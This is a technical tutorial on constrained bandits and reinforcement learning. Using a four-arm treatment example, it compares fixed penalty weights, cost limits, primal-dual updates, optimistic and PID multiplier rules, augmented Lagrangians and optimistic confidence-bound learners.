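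Szepesvári refutes this with two established facts. Every ordinary Markov decision process has an optimal policy that never randomises, but in some constrained ones every optimal policy randomises. In those problems, maximising the combined reward can return a policy that does not solve the constrained problem. The mistake is in the final step, because the best policy maximises the combined reward but other policies may maximise it too, and there are infinitely many of them when the best policy has to randomise.

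In the four-arm example, B, D and all their mixes tie at a weight of 1, but a learner's estimates will rarely tie exactly. If the learner estimates D's mean reward at 0.901 and its other estimates are correct, it plays D forever. If it estimates D's mean reward at 0.899 instead, it plays B forever.

Szepesvári's example has two states, left and right, and two rewards. The goal is to maximize the main reward while keeping the average of the second at or above 0. In the right state, the only action gives 1 on both rewards. In the left state, staying gives 0 on both, while moving right gives 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. If the discount factor is zero, only the first step counts, and the problem becomes a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees the state before choosing an arm.

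Suppose three quarters of all rounds start in the left state. Always moving gives an average second reward of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, which is too low. Always staying gives 0.25 on both rewards. The best policy moves in one third of the left-hand rounds, which lowers the second reward to 0 and raises the main reward to 0.5. The optimal multiplier is 1, so in the combined reward a move is worth 1 − 1 = 0, the same as staying. The combined reward is therefore the same however often the policy moves. If only 60% of rounds start on the left, the multiplier is still 1, but the best policy moves in two thirds of them.

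Szepesvári compares this with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each option a third of the time, Alice breaks even on average whatever she does, even if she always plays rock. But Bob could then switch to paper and beat her, and she can prevent this only by playing the even mix too. In the four-arm example, the opponent chooses the multiplier, and can lower the Lagrangian by raising the multiplier against D alone or reducing it against B alone. The correct mix is half B and half D, because its Lagrangian is 0.7 at every multiplier.

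An example from Elahi and colleagues has two arms, with outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1), and no moderate arm like B. The learner must maximize the first outcome while keeping the average of the second at 0.5 or more. Playing each arm half the time achieves an average of (0.5, 0.5), the best feasible result. If the weight on the second outcome is below 1, the learner always plays (1, 0) and violates the requirement. If the weight is above 1, it always plays (0, 1) and gets 0 on the first outcome.

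With several requirements, every policy can tie. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. The agent can solve the problem by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability, which puts it in each place a third of the time. With fixed weights, each step in the base earns a reward of 1 and each step in a region earns that region's weight. If the weights differ, the agent can earn the most without ever visiting the region with the lower weight. If they are equal and below 1, it spends half its time in the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If they are equal and above 1, it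 can stay in one region forever. If both are 1, which is the optimal multiplier for each requirement, every policy earns 1 per step, so the combined reward doesn't distinguish good policies from bad ones.

Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis looks too narrow for problems with limits of this kind. The result rules out a fixed reward over the same states and actions, but leaves open methods that change the multiplier as they run or use the limit to choose among the tied policies.

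### When a fixed weight is enough

A fixed weight works if the best behaviour is a single arm at a corner of the frontier, such as B at a limit of 0.2. Any weight inside the range of optimal multipliers then selects that arm, so the designer needs no precise value. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) mentions a related exception, in which the limit is close to the lowest or highest achievable value and one of the rewards dominates. At a limit of 0.01, the best mix is 95% A and 5% B, which earns 0.215. A weight of 2 selects A alone, which earns only slightly less, 0.2.

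A designer who sets the cost limit before knowing the arms is unlikely to set it exactly at a corner of the frontier, but with many arms this may not matter much. Playing the frontier arm just below the limit loses only the value of the unused part of the limit. That loss is 0.2 for B, but it would be at most 0.01 with arms at every 0.01 of cost along a frontier of the same slope. The four-arm example therefore overstates the problem for a fine range of doses.

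The other remedy is to add a term that makes the best mix unique. Entropy, −Σₐ pₐ ln pₐ, measures how evenly a mix spreads its probability. With a temperature T > 0, the learner maximises

Σₐ pₐ(rₐ − wcₐ) − T Σₐ pₐ ln pₐ.

Two different mixes cannot both be optimal here. Their average would have the same penalised score as their mean and a higher entropy, so it would beat them both. The unique solution is a softmax over the penalised scores:

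pₐ = exp((rₐ − wcₐ)/T) / Σ_b exp((r_b − wc_b)/T).

*Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) uses the same form to choose the action in each state and then solves for the multiplier. *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (2022) also relies on the optimal policy being unique at each multiplier.

At a temperature of 0.1, a weight of about 0.885 brings the cost to exactly the limit of 0.4. The mix is about 9% A, 30% B, 14% C and 47% D, and its reward is about 0.68. The learner gives up about 0.02 in reward, but the mix follows directly from the weight. At this temperature, a weight of λ* = 1 would reduce the cost more than necessary, to about 0.35, and lower the reward to about 0.62. The designer still has to find the right weight, which depends on the temperature.

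| Temperature | Weight that meets the limit | Reward | Cost if the weight is 0.02 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.885 | 0.677 | 0.409 |
| 0.05 | 0.973 | 0.689 | 0.417 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.476 |

Lowering the temperature recovers the lost reward but makes the cost more sensitive to the weight. As the temperature approaches zero, the cost approaches 0.6 for any weight below 1, and the original jump returns.

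The entropy term also gives every arm some chance of being chosen, as *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, so it is a poor choice if one of the arms should never be used. Lei, Tewari and Murphy (2017), by contrast, wanted variety in *An Actor-Critic Contextual Bandit Algorithm for Personalized Mobile Health Interventions*, because people start to ignore a phone app's prompts to exercise if they are predictable. Maximising the average reward alone can lead to a policy with no variety, so they subtracted a quadratic penalty that discourages probabilities near 0 and 1, which again makes the best policy unique. If prompting has no effect, that policy prompts half the time. They also proved that each fixed weight on this penalty corresponds to one limit on it, so in their setting a designer can use either.

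A common variant replaces entropy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a mix departs from a reference policy. The formula stays the same except that each exponential is multiplied by the arm's probability under the reference policy. *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (2024) derives the corresponding result for a "teacher" policy. If the reference policy is current practice, with 70% A and 10% each of B, C and D, the weight that meets the limit at a temperature of 0.1 falls to about 0.67, because staying close to that policy favours A and so already keeps the cost down. An arm that the reference policy never plays keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward and cost.

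A designer can also replace the weighted sum with a nonlinear formula. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) considers a straight frontier like the edge from B to D. A weighted sum selects the points between the ends only at one weight, where it selects them all at once. Formulas that raise each term to a power above 1 before adding them can select these points one at a time. The weighted maximum can do the same in the four-arm example. Applied to the average reward and cost of a mix, with twice as much weight on reward as on cost, it selects half B and half D. But the designer has to know the frontier to find those weights. The score of a mix is also no longer the average of its arms' scores, so a learner cannot maximise it by ranking arms.

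### Units and tuning

A weight converts units of cost into units of reward, so its effect depends on the units of both. If the hospital records side effects per hundred patients and leaves the reward as a fraction, the weights at which the choice of arm jumps move from 1 and 1.5 to 0.01 and 0.015, and a weight of 0.5 now selects A instead of D. If it records the reward per hundred patients and leaves the cost as a fraction, the jumps move to 100 and 150. The temperature is in units of reward, so it must be rescaled with the reward. Software that rescales rewards during training also changes the effective weight. A limit on cost is easier to convert because it doesn't depend on the units of reward. For example, 0.4 side effects per patient becomes 40 per hundred patients.

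Ramirez and colleagues argue that a suitable weight rarely carries over from one task or network to another, even when the units stay the same, because it depends on the shape of the trade-off. Several limits make the search harder because the designer has to choose their weights jointly. Neural networks can respond to a change in weight more smoothly than four separate arms, but testing each weight can require a full training run. In one experiment that Ramirez and colleagues replicated, which aimed to remove at least half of a network's parameters, a search by repeated halving needed seven runs to find a suitable weight.

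Ramirez and colleagues also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights on this requirement, spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. The weight that came closest to 70% gave 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for a method that adjusted the weight during training until it met the target. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15.

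### Naming a price or naming a limit

Sometimes the designer knows the right weight on cost. If a shop's reward is revenue and its cost is the money it pays for returned goods, both are in the same currency, so the shop should maximise the difference. If two arms tie, they are equally profitable and the shop can play either. Ramirez and colleagues also favour penalties for soft preferences and for proxy measures with no clear threshold, where a limit would be more exact than the problem warrants. They accept that a penalty is simple to implement and often good enough.

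Their case for limits applies to non-negotiable requirements and rests largely on accountability. Anyone who relaxes a limit has to change the stated number, while lowering a penalty's weight also relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning. If a language model must give no unsafe answers, a penalty may still let it give a few in exchange for slightly more helpful ones, even though nobody stated that trade. Limits do not remove every risk, since a model that meets one on training data can still break it on new data, but neither do penalties.

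A fixed weight and an average limit also have different effects when the arms change. Suppose a hospital uses a weight of 1.1, which selects B, and then an improved version of D helps every patient but still causes the side effect in six of ten. D's score rises from 0.24 to 0.34, above B's 0.28, so the learner switches to D. The side effect becomes three times as common, although nobody at the hospital decided to accept more harm. Under an average limit of 0.4, the rate of side effects would stay at four in ten, and the improvement would raise the average reward from 0.7 to 0.75.

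But a limit also allows harm for little benefit. Suppose C is unavailable and D helps only 52 patients in a hundred. The best mix under a limit of 0.4 is still half B and half D. Compared with B alone, this mix helps one more patient in a hundred and causes 20 more side effects. Even a weight of 0.1 would rule it out. A designer can combine the weight and the limit by maximising r − 0.1c while keeping the limit of 0.4. This gives B alone in the altered example, and half B and half D with the original four arms.

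## Adjusting the weight automatically

A designer who knows every arm's mean reward and cost can solve the linear program directly. A primal-dual method reaches the same multiplier more slowly, by repeatedly playing an arm, comparing its cost with the limit, and correcting λ. It is useful because it also works when the means are unknown or the policy is a neural network. The four-arm example uses known means, so the faults it shows come from the method rather than from estimation error. The limit of 0.4 again applies to the average cost.

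### The primal-dual loop

The method starts at λ = 0 and repeats two steps in every round:

1. Play the arm a with the highest penalised score rₐ − λcₐ.
2. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(cₐ − τ)).

Here η > 0 is the step size. Pulling an arm whose cost is above the limit raises the weight on cost, and pulling one whose cost is below the limit lowers it. With η = 0.1 and ties going to B, the four-arm example runs as follows.

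| Round | λ before | Arm played | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | D | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.02 | D | 0.04 |
| … | … | D | … |
| 50 | 0.98 | D | 1.00 |
| 51 | 1.00 | B | 0.98 |
| 52 | 0.98 | D | 1.00 |
| 53 | 1.00 | B | 0.98 |

D costs 0.2 more than the limit, so λ rises by 0.02 per round and reaches 1 after 50 rounds. B and D then alternate forever. The second step moves λ downhill on the dual function, whose slope is τ − cₐ. This function has a corner at its minimum, with slope −0.2 to the left and 0.2 to the right, so λ never settles there if the step size is constant.

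After 1,050 rounds, the learner has played D 550 times and B 500 times. This average policy has a cost of 0.4095 and a reward of 0.7095. After 10,050 rounds its cost is 0.401, and it keeps approaching the best mix, half B and half D. The last policy never approaches that mix because it is always B alone, with a cost of 0.2, or D alone, with a cost of 0.6. The learner alternates between them because the best behaviour is a mix. If the limit were 0.2, λ would rise to 1, the learner would switch to B, and λ would stay at 1 because B's cost is exactly the limit.

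### What the loop guarantees

Because of the maximum with zero, the new λ is never lower than λ + η(c − τ). Each round's excess cost is therefore at most the change in λ divided by η. Over T rounds starting from λ₁ = 0, the intermediate values cancel:

V(T) = Σₜ [c(aₜ) − τ] ≤ λ_{T+1}/η.

The multiplier λ is in effect a running total of the excess cost, scaled by η and never allowed to fall below zero. In the example, η = 0.1 and λ never exceeds 1, so the net violation never exceeds 1/0.1 = 10, however long the run.

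A similar argument limits the regret. The arm played has the highest score, so r(aₜ) + λₜ(τ − c(aₜ)) equals the dual function g(λₜ), which is at least r*. The regret of one round is therefore at most λₜ(τ − c(aₜ)). Squaring the update for λ and adding up the rounds gives

R(T) ≤ (η/2) Σₜ [c(aₜ) − τ]².

Each squared term is 0.04 here, so the regret is at most 0.002 per round. The actual regret after 1,050 rounds is −10, because the learner exceeded the cost budget by 10 and gained 1 unit of reward for each extra unit of cost. Halving η halves the bound on regret but doubles the bound on net violation. With η proportional to 1/√T, both bounds grow no faster than √T, so the bounds on the per-round averages shrink towards zero.

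The first 50 rounds add 10 to the positive violation, and every later play of D adds another 0.2. After 1,000 further rounds, the positive violation is 110, while the net violation is still 10.

### Harms that do not cancel

In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) call this offsetting "error cancellations". Their example is a vehicle that crashes into a wall in one episode and drives too cautiously in the next. The caution does not repair the vehicle, but the net violation may be zero. They note that earlier regret bounds for primal-dual learning in constrained Markov decision processes all allowed such cancellation. They also argue that the algorithms really do oscillate, so the problem is not just loose proofs.

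How much this matters depends on what a round is. If each round is one patient, alternation harms no more people than the even mix, so the positive violation of 110 overstates the problem. If each round is a month in which a hospital gives everyone the same treatment, all the patients in every second month get D, which the net violation does not reflect.

The oscillation also makes it harder to choose which policy to use after training. For a bandit, the average policy is just a list of four probabilities. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that, for a large policy, using the average means storing every policy from training and drawing one at random. The guarantee then holds only on average over the draw, and the policy drawn may far exceed the limit. Averaging the networks' parameters instead does not solve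 the problem. Moskovitz and colleagues tried this on a two-state task, and the averaged network did not converge, although averaging had worked when they represented the policy as a table. In practice, people usually deploy the last policy, which the guarantee does not cover.

### Choosing the step size

| Step size η | Rounds of D before the first switch | Excess cost by then | Range of λ afterwards | Long-run average reward |
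|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.9998 to 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 100 | 0.998 to 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 0.98 to 1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 to 2 | 0.55 |

With a small step size η, λ rises so slowly that the learner plays the most harmful arm for thousands of rounds. With a large step size of η = 10, one play of D raises λ from 0 to 2, where A has the best score, and one play of A brings λ back to 0. The learner then alternates between A and D and never plays B. Its average cost is 0.3 and its average reward is only 0.55, so even its average policy is suboptimal.

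Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found something similar in simulated robot tasks in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. Larger steps for the multiplier reduced the swings in cost, but very large ones made it jump between extremes and lowered the reward. The paper also notes that earlier convergence proofs needed the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. A learner that meets this condition may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

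*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* suggests the reverse, making the multiplier react faster than the policy. Suppose λ jumps to 2 whenever the mix is over the limit and to 0 whenever it is under, while the share of D changes by only one percentage point per round. The share then stays within about one percentage point of one half. As the post acknowledges, the general argument for this order relies on a theorem whose conditions the Lagrangian does not meet.

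### Why gradual changes still go round in circles

The alternation might seem to come only from putting all the probability on one arm. Suppose instead that the learner mixes B and D and adjusts the mix gradually, by small steps up the slope of the Lagrangian. Let x be the share of D minus one half, and let y be λ − 1. The Lagrangian is then

L = 0.7 − 0.4xy.

The learner changes x to raise L, which means lowering xy, and the multiplier update changes y to raise xy. Apart from the constants, this is the problem of minimizing xy over x and maximizing it over y, which Moskovitz and colleagues use as their test case. Its saddle point, where neither side can gain by moving alone, is x = y = 0, which corresponds to an even mix of B and D with a multiplier of 1.

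Gradient descent-ascent moves both variables by a small step along their own slopes:

x′ = x − ηy, y′ = y + ηx.

When we square x′ and y′ and add them, the cross terms cancel, leaving x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²). The squared distance from the saddle point therefore grows at every step, whatever the step size. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, and the distance doubles about every 139 steps. The distance grows because each step is at right angles to the line from the current point to the saddle point.

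In the hospital example, the share of D falls whenever the weight is above 1. While the share is above one half, the cost exceeds the limit and the weight keeps rising. The weight peaks when the share reaches one half, and because it is still above 1, the share keeps falling well below one half. Since a share must stay between 0 and 1, the spiral in a real bandit eventually hits those bounds. If x and y change in turn instead of at the same time, the spiral becomes a closed loop, which still does not lead to the centre.

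### Regularisation

One remedy adds friction to both variables. Ding, Wei and colleagues, in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, add an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic penalty on the multiplier. For a bandit, with a temperature κ > 0 that sets the strength of both terms, the updates are

pₐ ∝ pₐ^(1−ηκ) exp(η(rₐ − λcₐ)),

λ ← max(0, (1 − ηκ)λ + η(c(p) − τ)),

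where c(p) is the average cost of the current mix and the symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Without the factor 1 − ηκ, both rules would be ordinary gradual updates. With it, the multiplier shrinks slightly in every round, and the mix drifts slightly towards equal probabilities.

The regularised problem has a unique solution, and for small enough steps the last policy settles close to it. But this problem differs slightly from the original. If λ settles at a positive value, the second rule implies c(p) − τ = κλ, so the policy's cost exceeds the limit. In the four-arm example with κ = 0.1, λ settles at about 0.71 and the cost at 0.47. With κ = 0.01, the cost is 0.41. Tightening the limit in advance can remove this excess, and Ding and colleagues show that with a suitable margin the last policy eventually satisfies the original limit.

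Getting close to the true optimum requires a low temperature κ and a very small step size η. For an error of ε, Ding and colleagues set κ in proportion to ε² and η in proportion to ε⁴. They guarantee this error after about 1/ε⁶ rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They assume that each policy's values are known exactly and that at least one policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit.

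Müller and colleagues extend the result from one limit to several, with a guarantee of order 1/ε¹⁰. At ε = 0.1, the expression for one limit is a million and the expression for several is ten billion. These are worst-case bounds, and the method may converge much faster, but they guarantee little about a run of ordinary length. However, Müller and colleagues also use the regularised updates to prove that even the positive violation, which is the right quantity to bound, grows more slowly than the number of rounds when the learner also has to estimate rewards and costs.

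### Optimistic gradients

An optimistic update replaces the current slope with twice the current slope minus the previous one. This amounts to assuming that the latest change will happen again. Moskovitz and colleagues built their method ReLOAD (Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Ascent-Descent) on this idea. Written for a bandit with known means, its updates are

pₐ ∝ pₐ exp(η[rₐ − (2λₖ − λₖ₋₁)cₐ]),

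λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + η(2cₖ − cₖ₋₁ − τ)),

where cₖ is the average cost of the mix in round k. If the price has just risen from 0.98 to 1.00, the learner adjusts its mix as if it were 1.02. If the cost has just fallen from 0.50 to 0.45, the multiplier update uses 0.40, which equals the limit, so the price stops rising before it overshoots. On the xy problem these corrections bend the path inwards.

Moskovitz and colleagues prove that the last policy and multiplier converge for step sizes below 1/2. The proof uses how often a policy visits each state and takes each action, because the Lagrangian is linear in these frequencies. In a bandit, the frequencies are the mix of arms, so the theory fits well. In larger problems, Müller and colleagues object that nobody can carry out these exact updates efficiently, and Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory for the version that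 updates the policy directly.

Ding and colleagues analyse a related optimistic method that updates the policy directly. It takes a trial step using the previous slopes, measures the slopes at the trial point, and uses them for the real step from the original position. The error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. This guarantee is much better than the one for regularisation, but the factor depends on the problem and can be very close to 1. The proof also assumes that all optimal policies visit the states equally often, which is always true for a bandit because it has only one state. Ding and colleagues note that convergence for bandits already followed from results on two-player games.

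The difference shows in Walker, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for walking but must stay below a height limit. With an ordinary primal-dual method, averages over several training runs looked stable, but individual runs swung between walking upright, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which earned little. The last policy was usually one of the two. With ReLOAD, the robot learned to walk on its knees. In another test, an agent had to catch falling balls while limiting its time on the left side of the screen. With the ordinary method, the agent either lingered on the left or ignored the balls that fell there. With ReLOAD, it learned to stay on the right until the last moment, then move across and catch the ball.

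Changing only the multiplier update is not always enough, though it would let the learner keep its existing training method. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that for some problems, one optimistic player and one ordinary player do not converge, again using xy as the example.

### Proportional-integral-derivative control

Stooke and colleagues nevertheless change only the multiplier. They treat the cost as a quantity to hold at a set level, as a thermostat does with temperature, and λ as the control. The ordinary update is then integral control, because it adds up past errors. It reacts late, since λ depends on the accumulated excess and not on whether the cost is high at the moment. Their rule, PID for short, calculates three terms after each round:

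Δ = c − τ (the current excess),

I ← max(0, I + Δ) (the accumulated excess),

∂ = max(0, c − c_previous) (the latest rise in cost),

and then sets λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

The designer chooses the three coefficients. Setting K_P = K_D = 0 gives the ordinary update with step size K_I. The proportional term reacts at once when the cost crosses the limit. The derivative term reacts to rising costs even below the limit, so it can slow the cost's rise toward the limit. The integral term is still necessary because the weight usually has to be positive when the cost settles at the limit, and the other two terms vanish there.

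The damping is easiest to see in continuous time. If the learner changes its mix of B and D gradually, at a rate equal to the slope of the Lagrangian, the deviation x from an even mix follows

ẍ + 0.16 K_P ẋ + 0.16 K_I x = 0.

This is the equation of a mass on a spring, with K_P as the friction. With K_P = 0, the swings never die down. Curvature in the reward and cost can also provide friction, but a bandit's average reward and cost are linear in the mix, so they have none. Stooke and colleagues derive the general form of this equation for a constraint that must hold with equality, and leave a rigorous analysis and the choice of coefficients to future work. They warn that the derivative term may cause instability.

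Without the derivative term, setting K_P = K_I = η gives exactly the optimistic multiplier update of ReLOAD, as long as nothing is cut off at zero. The learner's own update stays ordinary. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that this rule converges for a class of problems that includes xy, although according to the lemma, optimism in the multiplier alone should not be enough for convergence.

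The proof of the lemma updates both players at the same time, whereas Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien update the multiplier first and then let the learner respond to the new value. The growth rates on xy, calculated for η = 0.1, show how much the order of the updates matters.

| Update | Timing | Long-run change in squared distance per step |
|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | same time | +1% |
| One optimistic | same time | +0.01% |
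| Both optimistic | same time | −1% |
| Both ordinary | in turn | none |
| Only the multiplier optimistic | in turn | −1% |

Even with simultaneous updates, raising K_P to twice K_I shrinks the squared distance by about 1% per step. The lemma holds for the updates it considers, but it does not rule out solving the problem by changing only the multiplier's update.

The positive result guarantees convergence from any starting point only for a convex objective with linear equality constraints and a unique solution. A cost limit is an inequality constraint, and for these Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove convergence only from starting points near a solution and under further conditions, including a strictly positive Lagrange multiplier for every limit that holds with equality. In a test by Ding and colleagues, PID control hardly oscillated but ended with a reward far below the optimum.

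The learner must also take only one gradient step between multiplier updates. The basic loop violates this condition because it moves all the probability to the best arm every time. With K_P = 1, K_I = 0.1 and K_D = 0, the learner plays D for 40 rounds instead of 50, then alternates between B and D as before, while λ swings between 0.58 and 1. No rule for λ can produce an even mix if the learner still puts all the probability on one arm every time.

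### Augmented Lagrangians

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove their result by showing that proportional-integral control imitates an older method, the augmented Lagrangian. For equality constraints and matching starting values, the two produce the same sequence of policies. The augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty to the ordinary one. For a single cost limit, the form that Lu and colleagues use is

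L_β(p, λ) = r(p) − (1/2β)[max(0, λ + β(c(p) − τ))² − λ²],

where r(p) is the average reward of the mix and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. As β approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary Lagrangian.

The quadratic term breaks the tie that makes the ordinary Lagrangian unhelpful at λ* = 1. With β = 10, B alone now scores 0.55, D alone 0.5, and the even mix 0.7. The learner therefore has to optimise over whole mixes instead of ranking arms. After finding the best mix, or nearly the best, Lu and colleagues update the multiplier by

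λ ← λ + (β/2) max(c(p) − τ, −λ/β).

The second term in the maximum prevents a very safe policy from pulling the price down too far. For the four arms with β = 10, the method gives:

| Iteration | λ | Best mix | Cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25% B, 75% D | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 37.5% B, 62.5% D | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 43.75% B, 56.25% D | 0.425 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 46.9% B, 53.1% D | 0.4125 | 0.9375 |

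The excess cost halves with each iteration, and the last policy converges to the optimum. The positive violation over all iterations adds up to only 0.2. But each iteration here is a complete optimisation, which is easy with four known arms. If finding each mix took hundreds of rounds with real patients, the safety of the policies tried along the way would matter too.

A larger β brings the cost under control sooner. In the example, β = 1 would make D alone the best choice in the first iteration, as in the basic loop. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show that the same trade-off applies to K_P, which corresponds to β in their equivalence. A larger value damps oscillations, but too large a value makes the optimisation ill-conditioned, so that progress is fast in some directions and very slow in others. They recommend using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly, rather than imitating it, if the learner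 takes many steps between multiplier updates.

Lu and colleagues prove that after about 1/ε² iterations, the last policy comes within ε of the best reward and within ε of meeting the cost limits. The theorem assumes a solver whose error in iteration t is at most of order 1/t². This is easy to meet for a bandit, because the problem is concave in the mix of arms and so every local maximum is a global one. In a Markov decision process the objective is not concave in the policy, but they give a suitable solver for policies stored as tables. With that solver, the method needs about 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations in total. They prove a similar result, up to an additive constant, for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, and rely on experiments for neural networks.

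## Learning unknown rewards and costs under an average limit

The limit in this section again applies to the average or total cost. When the means are unknown, the learner has to estimate them from its own plays, and each play adds to the total cost. Badanidiyuru and colleagues point to two more difficulties. The learner has to predict the total reward a mix would earn before the budget runs out, and it has to search among mixes, which far outnumber the arms.

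A learner can exceed the cost limit if it tests every arm for a fixed number of rounds, solves the linear program with the estimates, and keeps to the resulting mix. Suppose D causes the side effect in 55 of its first 100 plays, an ordinary deviation from the expected 60, and the other estimates are correct. The learner then gives D to 57% of patients instead of 50%, and the average cost stays at about 0.43 however long the trial lasts. Mahdavi, Yang and Jin (2012), in *Efficient Constrained Regret Minimization*, object to such plans because a mix that meets the estimated limit can violate the true one. They add that the right length for the test phase depends on the total number of rounds, which the learner may not know.

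Their alternative was LEWA (Lagrangian exponentially weighted average), an early primal-dual learner that keeps adjusting both the mix and the multiplier. Its regret grows no faster than √T and its violation no faster than T^(3/4). Over a million rounds, these expressions equal 1,000 and about 32,000. The guarantee assumes the learner sees the reward and cost of every arm in every round, including the arms it didn't play. Later methods only need to see the reward and cost of the played arm, and they reduce the violation to √T or less.

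### Optimism about both signals

UCB1 adds a margin to each arm's average reward so that the learner does not give up on an arm too early. With costs, the natural extension is to use a high estimate of the reward and a low estimate of the cost:

r⁺ₐ = average reward of arm a + margin,

c⁻ₐ = average cost of arm a − margin.

Both estimates stay between 0 and 1, and the margin shrinks as the learner plays the arm more often. With high probability, every true mean reward is below r⁺ₐ and every true mean cost is above c⁻ₐ. The best mix then has an estimated cost within the limit and an estimated reward of at least r*, so the learner cannot rule it out by mistake. If the learner used high estimates of cost instead, every unplayed arm would have an estimated cost of 1. No mix would appear feasible at the start, and the learner would need to know a safe arm in advance.

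Because the learner is optimistic, it exceeds the limit early on. Suppose the averages equal the true means, all margins are the same, and the learner solves the linear program with r⁺ and c⁻ at a limit of 0.4.

| Margin | Mix that looks best | Its true mean cost | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | D alone | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 25% B, 75% D | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 37.5% B, 62.5% D | 0.45 | 0.05 |
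| 0.01 | 47.5% B, 52.5% D | 0.41 | 0.01 |

In each row, the excess equals the margin because the observed averages equal the true means. In general, the excess can be up to twice the average margin of the arms in the mix, as long as the confidence bounds hold. This is because the mix looks feasible at the low estimates, which are one margin below the observed averages, and the true means can be another margin above those averages. By the UCB1 formula at round 10,000, the margin falls to 0.2 after 461 plays of an arm and to 0.1 after about 1,840. If the learner plays only D for those 461 rounds, it causes about 92 more side effects than the limit allows.

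The same argument bounds the total. An arm's margin is roughly proportional to 1/√n after n plays, so with K arms the margins add up to about √(KT) over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bounds both the regret and the positive violation, because it limits the excess in each round separately, without needing later rounds below the limit to offset it.

### When the budget ends the run

In bandits with knapsacks, the learner has to stop when it exhausts a budget, so early overspending reduces the reward it can collect later. For example, a learner with a cost budget of 400 for 1,000 rounds may have to stop before the last round if it overspends early.

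| Behaviour | Rounds played | Budget used | Total reward | Reward per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1,000 | 0 | 200 | no cost |
| B alone | 1,000 | 200 | 500 | 2.5 |
| C alone | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 1.5 |
| D alone | about 667 | 400 | 600 | 1.5 |
| Half B, half D | about 1,000 | 400 | about 700 | 1.75 |

Ranking arms by reward per unit of cost ignores the limited number of rounds. B ranks highest among the arms that have any cost, but playing B alone earns only 500 because half of the budget is left when the rounds run out. The dual solution sets prices of 0.3 per round and 1 per unit of cost. At these prices, B and D each earn exactly 1 unit of reward per unit of value used, while A earns about 0.67 and C about 0.86.

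Badanidiyuru and colleagues' PrimalDualBwK algorithm learns these prices. It scores each arm using a high estimate of its reward and low estimates of its resource consumption. After each play, it multiplies the price of each resource by a factor that depends on how much of that resource the arm used. Their other algorithm, BalancedExploration, discards the mixes that are clearly worse than the best one, then explores each arm as much as the remaining mixes allow. They do not specify an efficient way to carry out its optimisation step.

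With K arms, a smallest budget B and a best achievable total reward OPT, the regret of PrimalDualBwK is at most of the order

√(K·OPT) + OPT·√(K/B),

ignoring logarithmic factors. In the example, the two terms are about 53 and 70, or 18% of the best reward of 700. If the budget and the number of rounds are both a hundred times larger, the bound is only ten times larger, and its share of the best reward falls to 1.8%. No algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. The proof uses arms that all earn 1 per play and differ only in how much of a resource they use, with one arm using slightly less than the others. Unknown costs alone are therefore enough to make the problem hard.

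### An optimistic linear program in every round

UcbBwK, which Agrawal and Devanur introduced in 2014, applies optimism directly. In each round, the learner takes these steps:

1. Calculate r⁺ₐ and c⁻ₐ for every arm.
2. Reduce the cost limit from τ to τ(1 − s), where s is a small safety margin.
3. Solve the linear program with these estimates and the reduced limit.
4. Draw an arm from the resulting mix, play it, and update that arm's averages.
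5. Stop when the rounds or the budget run out.

The second step compensates for the low estimates of cost. In the table of margins, a margin of 0.1 led to a true cost of 0.5. If the learner had solved the program with a limit of 0.3, it would have chosen half B and half D, and the true cost would have been exactly 0.4. Sankararaman and Slivkins give the formula

s = 3[√((K/B) ln(KdT)) + (K/B)(ln(KdT))²],

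where d is the number of resources, including time. For the four arms, d = 2.

| Rounds | Budget | Reduction s | Limit the learner uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 332% | none possible |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 17% | 0.334 |
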